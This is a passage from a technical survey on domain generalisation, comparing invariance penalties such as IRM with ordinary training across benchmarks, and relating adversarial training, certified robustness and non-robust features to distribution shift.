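
An analyst who uses an invariance penalty has to choose its strength. In the hospital example, suppose the analyst tries several strengths and keeps the rule with the lowest error on held-out patients from A and B. Pooled least squares has an error of 0.17 there, equal weights on the two features have 0.30, and $X_1$ alone has 1. The analyst will always choose a penalty of zero, because ERM by definition minimises this error. Invariance methods tuned this way tend to become ERM, so a tie between them and ERM is partly a result of the tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that most of their algorithms have settings under which they behave like ERM.

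When the test domain in Coloured MNIST is the one with the reversed colours, tuning on held-out training images discards the networks that have learned to ignore colour. A network that follows colour gets 85% of those images right, while one that uses only shape cannot exceed 75%.

| Accuracy on Coloured MNIST (%) | Training domains | Leave one out | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
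| IRM | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 |
| REx | 51.8 | 36.9 | 67.0 |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM leads ERM by ten points when researchers tune both methods on the test domain, but by only half a point when they tune on held-out data from the training domains. When they tune by leaving out one training domain at a time, the lead is 3.6 points, which is less than the standard error of IRM's score. Coloured MNIST has only three domains, so with one held out for testing and another for tuning, each network trains on a single domain, and IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

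Tuning on the test domain is not a fair test, because nobody has labelled data from an environment they haven't yet encountered. Tuning on held-out data from the training domains assumes that the new domain resembles them, and tuning on a domain left out of training assumes that old and new domains are random draws from one larger population of domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

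### Methods suited to one kind of shift

Coloured MNIST also differs from the other six datasets in what changes between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in a 2020 version of the paper that the link between image and label changes in Coloured MNIST, while only what the images look like probably changes in the others. In Ye and colleagues' terms, Coloured MNIST tests correlation shift, and most of the others test diversity shift.

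Ye and colleagues used their two measures to sort benchmarks into two groups, one dominated by each kind of shift, and compared algorithms on both. Algorithms that did well on one group had limitations on the other. The DomainBed scores fit this pattern. With tuning on the test domain, IRM gains ten points over ERM on Coloured MNIST but averages 66.7% on the other six datasets, compared with 70.5% for ERM. REx gains nine points and averages 68.4%. CORAL gains less than one point on Coloured MNIST and averages 71.0% on the rest.

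IRM and REx try to discard features whose link to the label differs between training domains. When a model trained on photographs and paintings has to classify sketches, there may be no such features. The model struggles because it has never seen a sketch, and discarding features does not fix that. Matching the distribution of features across domains is not a reliable remedy either. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that such matching is neither necessary nor sufficient for success in a new domain.

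Naturally occurring shifts gave similar results. WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes tissue slides from new hospitals, satellite images from later years and photographs from new wildlife cameras. IRM, CORAL and group DRO generally did no better than ERM on it and sometimes did worse. The main exception was CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and a model can go wrong by treating the mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. All three methods improved accuracy on the worst group in this dataset, where the spurious feature is known and labelled.

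### Causal features in tabular data

An image network has to learn its features, so when IRM fails, the cause might be poor optimisation. Tabular data allows a more direct test because its variables are named and an analyst can pick out the causes by hand. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that research on distribution shift has mostly neglected tabular data, although it is the most common kind in practice.

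*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models trained on all features with models trained only on hand-picked causal features, meaning those that influence the outcome. It used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains, and tested the models in a new domain. The models with all features were more accurate in all 16 tasks, in the new domain as well as the old one. Methods designed for causal learning did no better than standard models restricted to the causal features. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or picked variables that predicted no better than the hand-picked ones.

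This result may be consistent with the theory. In the hospital example, the pooled rule beats $X_1$ alone at every hospital whose analyser has a noise variance below 1.4, which is more than four times B's. If the domains in the 16 tasks differ by less than roughly this much, the theory predicts that using all features will do better than using only the causal ones. Causal features protect against the worst case, so performance under typical shifts is a poor measure of their value.

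The models with causal features also lost at least as much accuracy from the old domain to the new one as the models with all features. Mild shifts cannot fully explain this, because the error of $\hat Y = X_1$ does not change from hospital to hospital.

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, since nobody knows the true causes of, say, unemployment. Their conclusions held, however, when they varied the classification. But the invariance guarantee requires all the direct causes. Surveys of workers or patients rarely record them all, and relabelling features cannot supply the missing ones. The study is therefore good evidence that analysts cannot get stable predictions just by keeping the causal columns of an ordinary dataset. It does not show how causal predictors would perform with a complete dataset or under a severe shift.

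### Can the benchmarks detect the problem?

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the test domain. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line" because the models fall along a rising line when test-domain accuracy is plotted against training-domain accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks cannot show whether a model relies on spurious features.

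For the hospital example, the table gives the error of four rules in two possible test hospitals, one where the analyser is slightly worse than B's and one where it is much worse.

| Weight on the lab reading | Error in A and B | Test hospital with $v=0.4$ | Test hospital with $v=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 2.75 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 6.97 |

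When models are tested on the first hospital, relying more on the spurious feature improves both training and test scores. A researcher using this benchmark would rank the causal rule last and conclude that ERM is robust. Testing on the second hospital reverses the ranking.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. They prove that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line, a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy in the training and test domains, disappears. An auditor can therefore test a benchmark by training many models of varying quality and computing this correlation. If it is strong and positive, the benchmark is unsuitable for detecting reliance on spurious features. Most of the leading datasets they audited failed this test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI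 Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS and found spurious correlations to be a real concern in CivilComments, where invariance methods had done well.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that designers of future benchmarks look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most, but a test set would not reveal this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs already had tubes.

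The test works better for rejecting a benchmark than for approving one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy in one domain fall as accuracy in the other rises. So a benchmark without accuracy on the line may have a problem with its labels rather than with spurious features.

The rejected benchmarks may still be useful for evaluating methods under common shifts. If in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together on most naturally occurring datasets, then ERM may be adequate for most natural shifts, and testing only on the exceptions would make invariance methods look more useful than they usually are. A hospital buying a model wants to know how it will perform under the shifts likely to occur there, including mild ones.

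But a positive correlation across a whole test set can hide a negative one within it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a search for groups of test cases on which better models do worse. In some benchmarks, it found groups that made up more than half of the test data, with correlations as low as −0.9. Such a search will find some of these groups by chance, so it matters whether they have anything in common. The groups found in chest X-rays did. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, models with better overall diagnosis did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity, so choosing the model with the best average would have been a mistake for those patients.

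### Large pretrained models

Much of the progress on DomainBed's datasets since 2021 has come from better pretrained networks. PromptStyler, a 2023 method, reached 65.5% accuracy on DomainNet, compared with 40.9% for ERM in the original study. It builds on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. The gain is far larger than any training penalty produced, but it does not show that CLIP generalizes to unfamiliar styles, because the web is full of sketches, clip art and paintings.

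Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by training CLIP models on web images, excluding those in the same styles as the test set. Much of the advantage disappeared, and they conclude that web-scale training creates only "the illusion" of generalising to new domains. The distinction matters little to a user who has to classify sketches today, since a model trained on sketches is good enough, but it matters for shifts that the web doesn't contain, such as a new type of scanner.

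The original DomainBed networks had a milder form of the same problem because they started from weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test domains, to prevent this leakage of information about the test domain.

More data and larger models also do not remove spurious correlations in the data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models' general accuracy on ImageNet with their accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, where gender predicts hair colour, and in UrbanCars, a much harder test with two spurious features. As the title indicates, scale alone did not solve the problem. A buyer who checks only general accuracy will not learn how well a model performs on its worst group.

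### Small samples

Invariance might help more when data are scarce, because a network trained on few examples may be more likely to rely on a shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested this on a version of Coloured MNIST, with five runs for each method.

| Training images | ERM | IRM | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

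IRM's lead shrank from three points to one as the sample grew. Both leads are at most about two standard errors, so the evidence for either is weak. Removing the colour from the images added 13 points with 500 images, which suggests that an analyst who knows the spurious feature should delete it rather than rely on a penalty to detect it. With 2,000 images, ERM was already within three points of the network trained on grey images, so no method could have gained much.

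The paper's theory links success to spurious signals that are simple and shift strongly, as in Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. These conditions are less likely to hold in datasets like most of those in DomainBed, where the shifts are subtle and spread over many features.

A general guarantee for small samples is still missing. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, offers one for predictors trained with a penalty on complexity. With $E$ training domains of $N$ cases each, the bound on how far the error in new domains exceeds the training error is

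$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}}+2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d,$$

where $\beta$ limits how much the training error can change if someone swaps one domain for another, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between training and test domains on a scale from 0 to 0.83. A stronger penalty reduces $\beta$, but nothing the analyst does in training reduces $\bar d$, as Zheng acknowledges. Once $\bar d$ exceeds 0.35, the second term is larger than $M$ and the bound is empty.

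The first term is also too small, because the proof rescales the deviation without rescaling $\beta$ to match. For example, with 100 almost identical domains of one case each and a fixed predictor that is wrong half the time, swapping one domain changes the observed error rate by at most 0.01, so $\beta=0.01$. The theorem then implies that the observed rate is five or more percentage points too low with probability less than $e^{-5000}$. The true probability is about 18%, the same as getting 45 or fewer heads in 100 coin tosses.

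### Where gains appear

The IRM gain that different research groups have reproduced is on Coloured MNIST, an artificial dataset with one simple spurious feature, and it is large only when researchers tune on the test domain. Gains on natural data have mostly come from methods that receive extra information about the shift. Group labels helped on CelebA and CivilComments. Anchor regression, which uses known differences between hospitals, gave gains of a few per cent on intensive care data.

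Matched pairs also provide such information. Bai and colleagues found that the pairs improved ERM too, which suggests that the information in them matters more than the choice of training objective.

Unlabelled data from the new domain can also help, depending on the method. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST with very few unlabelled test images. Most did poorly, some worse than ERM. Methods that match the overall distribution of features tend to align the backgrounds or colours instead of the objects. The paper's method trains against a range of plausible test distributions, and improved on ERM's accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Coloured MNIST.

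The order in which data were collected can sometimes replace environment labels, as *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) shows. In its example, a robot learns from demonstrations while the colour of its table occasionally changes slightly. A detector runs a betting test on the network's features, in collection order, against the hypothesis that nothing is changing. Its winnings grow when the features reveal a shift, and training penalises the network for those winnings, which pushes it to ignore the colour. In a simulation, a robot trained in the ordinary way failed when the table had a very different colour, while the features learned by the new method still worked.

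In all these cases, the training data contain some trace of the later change, and the change is large enough to make the shortcut harmful. In the hospital example, a rule with equal weights on dose and lab reading beats pooled least squares once the new analyser's noise variance exceeds 0.5, which is not far above the 0.3 in hospital B. The purely causal rule does so only above 1.4. Modest protection therefore helps under much milder shifts than full invariance does, but an analyst who tunes on patients from A and B will choose neither.

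## Adversarial training and its link to invariance penalties

Invariance methods need data from several environments, or some other information about what changes. Adversarial training can work with a single dataset because it generates its own altered inputs. Researchers developed it as a defence against tampering, but later found that the formula for its objective is similar to the penalty in invariant risk minimisation (IRM). This similarity raised the question of whether one method could protect against both tampering and distribution shift.

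### Norm balls and the two steps of training

An adversary is usually limited to a norm ball, the set of inputs within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Two common measures of distance are the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change $\delta$, which is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, which takes all the changes into account. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 allows an adversary to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by about 8/255 each.

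How far an opponent can move a score depends heavily on the norm used to limit the perturbation. For the earlier linear score, with 1,000 inputs each weighted 0.01, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1 allows a change of 10, while an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 allows a change of only about 0.32.

The objective of Mądry and colleagues is the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss within each input's ball. Training alternates between two steps:

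1. Inner maximisation: keep the network fixed and look for the most damaging change to each training image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The algorithm moves the image a little in that direction, pulls it back if it has left the ball, and repeats.
2. Outer minimisation: keep the altered images fixed, with their original labels, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on them.

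The algorithm must then search again, because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones for the adjusted network. Danskin's theorem justifies the second step. It implies that if the search has found the true maximum, reducing the loss at that point also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

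The inner search could get stuck at a point with low loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images. The searches ended at many different places, but the losses there were similar and had no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it can't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

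Training also requires a large enough network. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label, even though they could learn the task from unaltered images. Networks trained against a weak, one-step attack with a large $\varepsilon$ learned to handle that attack but still failed against the stronger one.

| Results from 2017 | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, strongest attack tried |
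|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, $\varepsilon=0.3$ of the brightness range | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, $\varepsilon=8$ of 255 levels | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, even the one-step attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4%. Networks were much harder to defend on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by eight percentage points, and the attack still succeeded on more than half.

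### Tested and certified accuracy

The 45.8% figure depends on the attack. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against the twenty-step attack. Accuracy under tested attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may exist. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had done well in tests.

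Certified accuracy is the share of inputs whose predictions have been proved correct under every allowed change. The true share may be higher, because a proof can fail even when no damaging change exists. Exact verification was practical only for moderately sized networks in 2019, so Cohen and colleagues used a method that treats the network as a black box.

Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy with a base network $f$, and returns the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

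$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

If the winning label has probability at least $p>\tfrac12$, then $g$ gives that label everywhere within an $\ell_2$ radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$.

The proof asks how much damage a shift of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ could do to the vote. All we know about $f$ is that it gives the winning label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies around $x$. The worst possible $f$ would put all its other labels on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, where the shifted noise is most likely to land. Even then, the winning label keeps a share of

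$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert<R$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.64. A shift of 0.5 could reduce the vote from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

For a neural network, $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes, the standard procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image and replaces $p$ with a lower confidence limit, which leaves a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If the limit is not above one half, the method abstains. Sampling also caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$, because the lower limit for $p$ is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

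A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate covers every change within the ball, including those from attacks not yet invented, but no change outside it. Replacing a pasture with a desert alters thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 gives no assurance about an image of a cow in a desert.

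### A norm ball as a ball of distributions

Adversarial training looks like a method for single inputs, but it is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Measure the distance between two populations by how far the most-moved case has to travel when one population turns into the other in the best possible way. This is the Wasserstein distance of order infinity, $W_\infty$. If labels stay fixed, then

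$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P,P_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,y)]=\mathbb E_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The maximum can move inside the average because the ball lets each case move independently. Every population in the ball on the left comes from moving each case by at most $\varepsilon$, so no case can contribute more than its own worst loss. Moving every case to its worst point produces a population that is also in the ball and in which every case reaches this limit.

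*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) limits the average cost of moving cases instead of the largest move. If the cost $c$ is the squared distance and the average may not exceed 0.01, an adversary with 100 images can move all of them by 0.1, or move one by 1 and leave the rest alone. The worst-case loss under this limit is at least as high as when each case must individually stay within the same cost.

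Finding the worst population in such a ball is intractable for deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues charge the opponent a price $\gamma$ for each unit of cost:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)\big],\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

The hospital example shows how this works. Take a linear rule with weights $b$ whose prediction for a patient is off by $r$, and let the opponent change the patient's features but not the severity. Then

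$$\phi_\gamma=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-\lVert b\rVert^2}\,r^2\qquad\text{if }\gamma>\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The change that maximizes the penalized loss is proportional to $r$, so the adversary moves patients with large errors furthest. If the penalty weight is less than $\lVert b\rVert^2$, the adversary can always make a larger change that adds more to the loss than to the penalty, so the penalized loss has no upper bound.

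For a neural network, a large enough penalty on changes to the input similarly makes the inner problem of finding the worst change easy to solve, provided that the loss is smooth. The network therefore needs smooth activation functions instead of the common ReLU, which has a kink at zero and makes the inner problem NP-hard. A large penalty corresponds to a small ball, so the method is reliable only for small changes.

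In return, it provides a guarantee for the population, not just the training data. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for every radius $\rho$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

Here $W_c$ is the average cost of moving one population to the other, and the last term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. For pooled least squares on hospitals A and B, with $\gamma=4$, $\rho=0.01$ and unlimited data, the right-hand side and the true worst case are both 0.243 to three decimals. Without any change, the error is 0.167. With real networks the last term can be large, and Sinha and colleagues warn that the bound may be too loose for security-critical uses.

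On MNIST, their method kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. It did better than other forms of adversarial training when the changes were imperceptible, but worse when they were large.

A Wasserstein ball also treats all features alike unless the analyst changes the transport cost. A ball with $\rho=7.5$ is large enough to include the new hospital with its bad analyser. The worst-case error in that ball is 7.5 for pooled least squares and 14.0 for $X_1$ alone, because the ball also contains populations in which $X_1$ itself is wrong. In the new hospital, the errors are 6.97 and 1, respectively. An analyst who chose the rule with the smaller worst-case error would therefore choose pooled least squares, which is the worse rule for that hospital.

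### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small changes fool networks because networks use real patterns in the data that people cannot see and that a small change can reverse. This is an alternative to the explanation that training leaves random flaws in networks.

They define a feature as any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y=\pm1$, its usefulness is $\mathbb E[y f(x)]$. A useful feature is robust if it still points towards the label after the worst allowed change, that is, if

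$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is above zero. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

Suppose each of 1,000 pixels averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent normal noise of variance 1. Each pixel alone is only weakly informative, but their sum gives the right class 99.9% of the time. If an adversary moves every pixel by 0.2 toward the other class, accuracy falls to 0.1%, and the sum's usefulness, measured as its correlation with the class label, goes from 0.95 to −0.95. A single measurement that averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with the same noise, is right 97.7% of the time, and still 96.4% after a change of 0.2. Ordinary training would give weight to both, and it does not favor the second for being more robust.

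Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets. They built the first using an adversarially trained network. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. The altered images kept the features that the robust network used, while other features no longer had any systematic relationship with the label. A new network trained normally on these images was accurate on the original test set and fairly robust to attack. When they built the images using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the images were not just a way of copying the first network's weights.

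In the second experiment, they altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog, with changes too small to notice, might be labelled "cat". The whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images did well on the original, correctly labelled test set. In one version, all images of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from visible shapes would call an ordinary dog a cat. The new network could do well only by using the invisible patterns. This also explains why a change designed to fool one network often fools another, since two networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

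The experiments show that non-robust features exist and are enough for good accuracy, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit these features. No network can learn to classify ordinary images from these examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights.

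Other critics question what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case, removing them would also remove some of what makes a dog look like a dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reasons that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that they fail this test.

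Ilyas and colleagues' account made a single remedy for adversarial perturbation and distribution shift look plausible. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any signal that predicts the label, including an invisible pattern that an attacker can reverse or a green background that will be missing from photos taken on a beach. A method that made networks rely on fewer fragile signals might help with both problems.

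However, a model can have one kind of fragility without the other. The invisible patterns in the second experiment still predicted the labels of new test images, and they might do so in every environment. Conversely, an opponent who can change each pixel by only 8 levels cannot turn a pasture into a desert, so a model that withstands such an opponent may still fail when the background changes.

### Three penalties on the same gradient

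Xin and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically. Let $g$ be the gradient of one case's loss with respect to its input $x$. If a change $\delta$ is small, it raises the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$. An opponent with an $\ell_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$ does best by moving in the direction of $g$, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. To first order, then, adversarial training is ordinary training plus the penalty

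$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\,\lVert g\rVert.$$

Now suppose that the opponent has to apply one and the same change to every case in environment $e$. The average loss rises by $\mathbb E_e[g]\cdot\delta$, and the most damaging choice gives the penalty

$$\varepsilon\,\big\lVert\mathbb E_e[g]\big\rVert.$$

This is never larger than the average of $\lVert g\rVert$ in the same environment, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. Xin and colleagues propose training against such shared changes, a method called domain-wise adversarial training (DAT).

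The practical version of IRM penalises the effect of scaling all predictions in an environment up or down. In a network made of linear pieces without constant terms, multiplying the input by 1.01 multiplies the prediction by 1.01. Scaling the predictions therefore has the same effect as moving every input $x$ a little in the direction of $x$ itself, and the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\big(\mathbb E_e[x\cdot g]\big)^2.$$

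DAT's penalty averages the gradients over an environment, as IRM does, but uses the worst direction within a limit, as adversarial training does. Constant terms in the network add a correction inside this average.

In the extreme case where each environment contains a single example and the perturbation must point along $x$, the squared DAT penalty equals $\varepsilon^2$ times the IRM penalty, apart from the correction. This equivalence is weak because IRM is meant to compare relationships across environments, and one example is not enough to show a relationship. This case also fixes the direction of the perturbation, which adversarial training would normally choose.

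The weighting by $x$ matters a lot in the hospital example. The table gives the three penalties for squared loss and normally distributed variables, with $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ set to 1.

| Penalty | Pooled least squares, hospital A | Pooled least squares, hospital B | $X_1$ alone, either hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| DAT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0 |

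The IRM penalty favours the causal rule, but the adversarial penalty is more than twice as large for the causal rule as for pooled least squares. For a linear rule, the gradient is proportional to the error, and the causal rule has larger errors in these hospitals. The DAT penalty is the same for both rules because their errors average zero in each hospital. A shared change only shifts means, so DAT fails on this example for the same reason as anchor regression.

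Without the first-order approximation, a shared change adds $\varepsilon^2\lVert b\rVert^2$ to the loss, which is the usual ridge regression penalty on large coefficients. This penalty is also larger for the causal rule, at 1 compared with 0.72, so similar formulas can lead to opposite choices.

### Changing a whole environment at once

Xin and colleagues expected DAT to work on images partly because photographs from one environment often share a background, such as grass, while the animals in them differ in shape and position. A single perturbation chosen to raise the loss across all of these photographs should therefore affect mostly the background, and training against it should make the network rely on the background less. The algorithm keeps one perturbation for each environment, updates it with every batch of images to raise their average loss, and trains the network on the perturbed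 batch.

Xin and colleagues tested DAT on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds. The new background came from another picture of the same class in the training images and from a random class in the test images. Ordinary training (ERM) reached 71.9% accuracy on the test images and DAT reached 72.6%, a difference of about 29 of 4,185 images. The paper gives no error bars, but the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.7 points with that many images. This is as large as the gain, so the test provides little evidence that DAT removes reliance on backgrounds.

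They also compared the methods on four benchmarks, including NICO, a set of photographs of objects in varying contexts.

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | Adversarial training | DAT | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 58.5 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 70.5 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| PACS | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 42.0 |

DAT's only large gain is on Coloured MNIST and, like IRM's gain there, it depends on tuning on the test domain. With tuning on the training domains, DAT scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. Even with tuning on the test domain, DAT classified only 47.5% of the digits correctly in the environment with reversed colours, which is worse than guessing. On NICO, DAT's half-point gain is well within the error of 1.7 points. Over six DomainBed datasets, DAT averaged 71.2%, compared with 70.9% for ERM and 71.8% for CORAL.

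The limit on the size of the shared change also needs careful tuning. On NICO, limits about ten times as large as the best ones reduced accuracy to between 66.6% and 71.2%.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang et al., 2022) also found little benefit from giving each image its own adversarial perturbation. Doing so raised average accuracy over four datasets from 71.1% to 71.2%, but lowered accuracy on NICO from 70.7% to 68.2%. Accuracy on NICO fell sharply as the perturbations grew, but much less when all images in an environment shared one perturbation. Large perturbations matter here because real shifts in background or style are far bigger than the invisible changes made by an attack.

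They then restricted the shared change further with two methods. One mixes a few changes for each environment. The other builds a single change as the product of two narrow matrices, which favours repetitive patterns like those of grass or snow. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an unrestricted change has 50,176 free values per colour channel, while a product with an inner dimension of 10 has 4,480. Both methods outperformed ERM and ordinary adversarial training on DomainBed.

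### Similar accuracy, different guarantees

Networks with similar average accuracy on shifted images can differ in robustness. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, compared networks on MNIST digits under shear, which slants a digit sideways. No simple norm ball describes a slant, so they trained a generator to produce slanted versions of a digit from the digit and a short code $z$. The perturbation set for a digit contains every image the generator can produce from that digit with $\lVert z\rVert\le\delta$.

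A verifier then tries to prove that a network labels every image in this set correctly. It first replaces the curved functions in the generator with straight-line bounds, which are easier to reason about. If it finds a counterexample that the real functions could not produce, it tightens the bounds near that point and tries again. Wu and colleagues checked 500 correctly classified digits for each network.

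| Training | Accuracy, original digits | Accuracy, slanted digits | Proved robust, $\delta=0.05$ | Proved robust, $\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial training | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Training on generated shifts | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

IRM and adversarial training score within a point of each other on slanted digits and on the smaller perturbation set. On the larger set, the verifier proved robustness for twice as many digits with adversarial training as with IRM, and IRM did worse than even ERM. With 500 digits, chance cannot explain a gap of 37 points. Part of the gap could still come from the verifier's time limit, because a digit without a proof may still be robust. The study covers only one shift and small networks, and its proofs apply to real slants only to the extent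 that the generator reproduces them accurately.

The networks in the last row had the largest advantage. They trained on examples of the shift itself, which neither IRM nor adversarial training used, and were 17 points more accurate on slanted digits than the better of those two methods.

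## How adversarial training changes reliance on spurious features

Adversarially trained networks were eight percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones on slanted digits, although neither had seen a slanted digit in training. Adversarial training can have the opposite effect on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it makes networks rely more on backgrounds, so they lose more accuracy when the backgrounds change. The cause is easiest to see in linear regression.

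### What an attacker adds to each error

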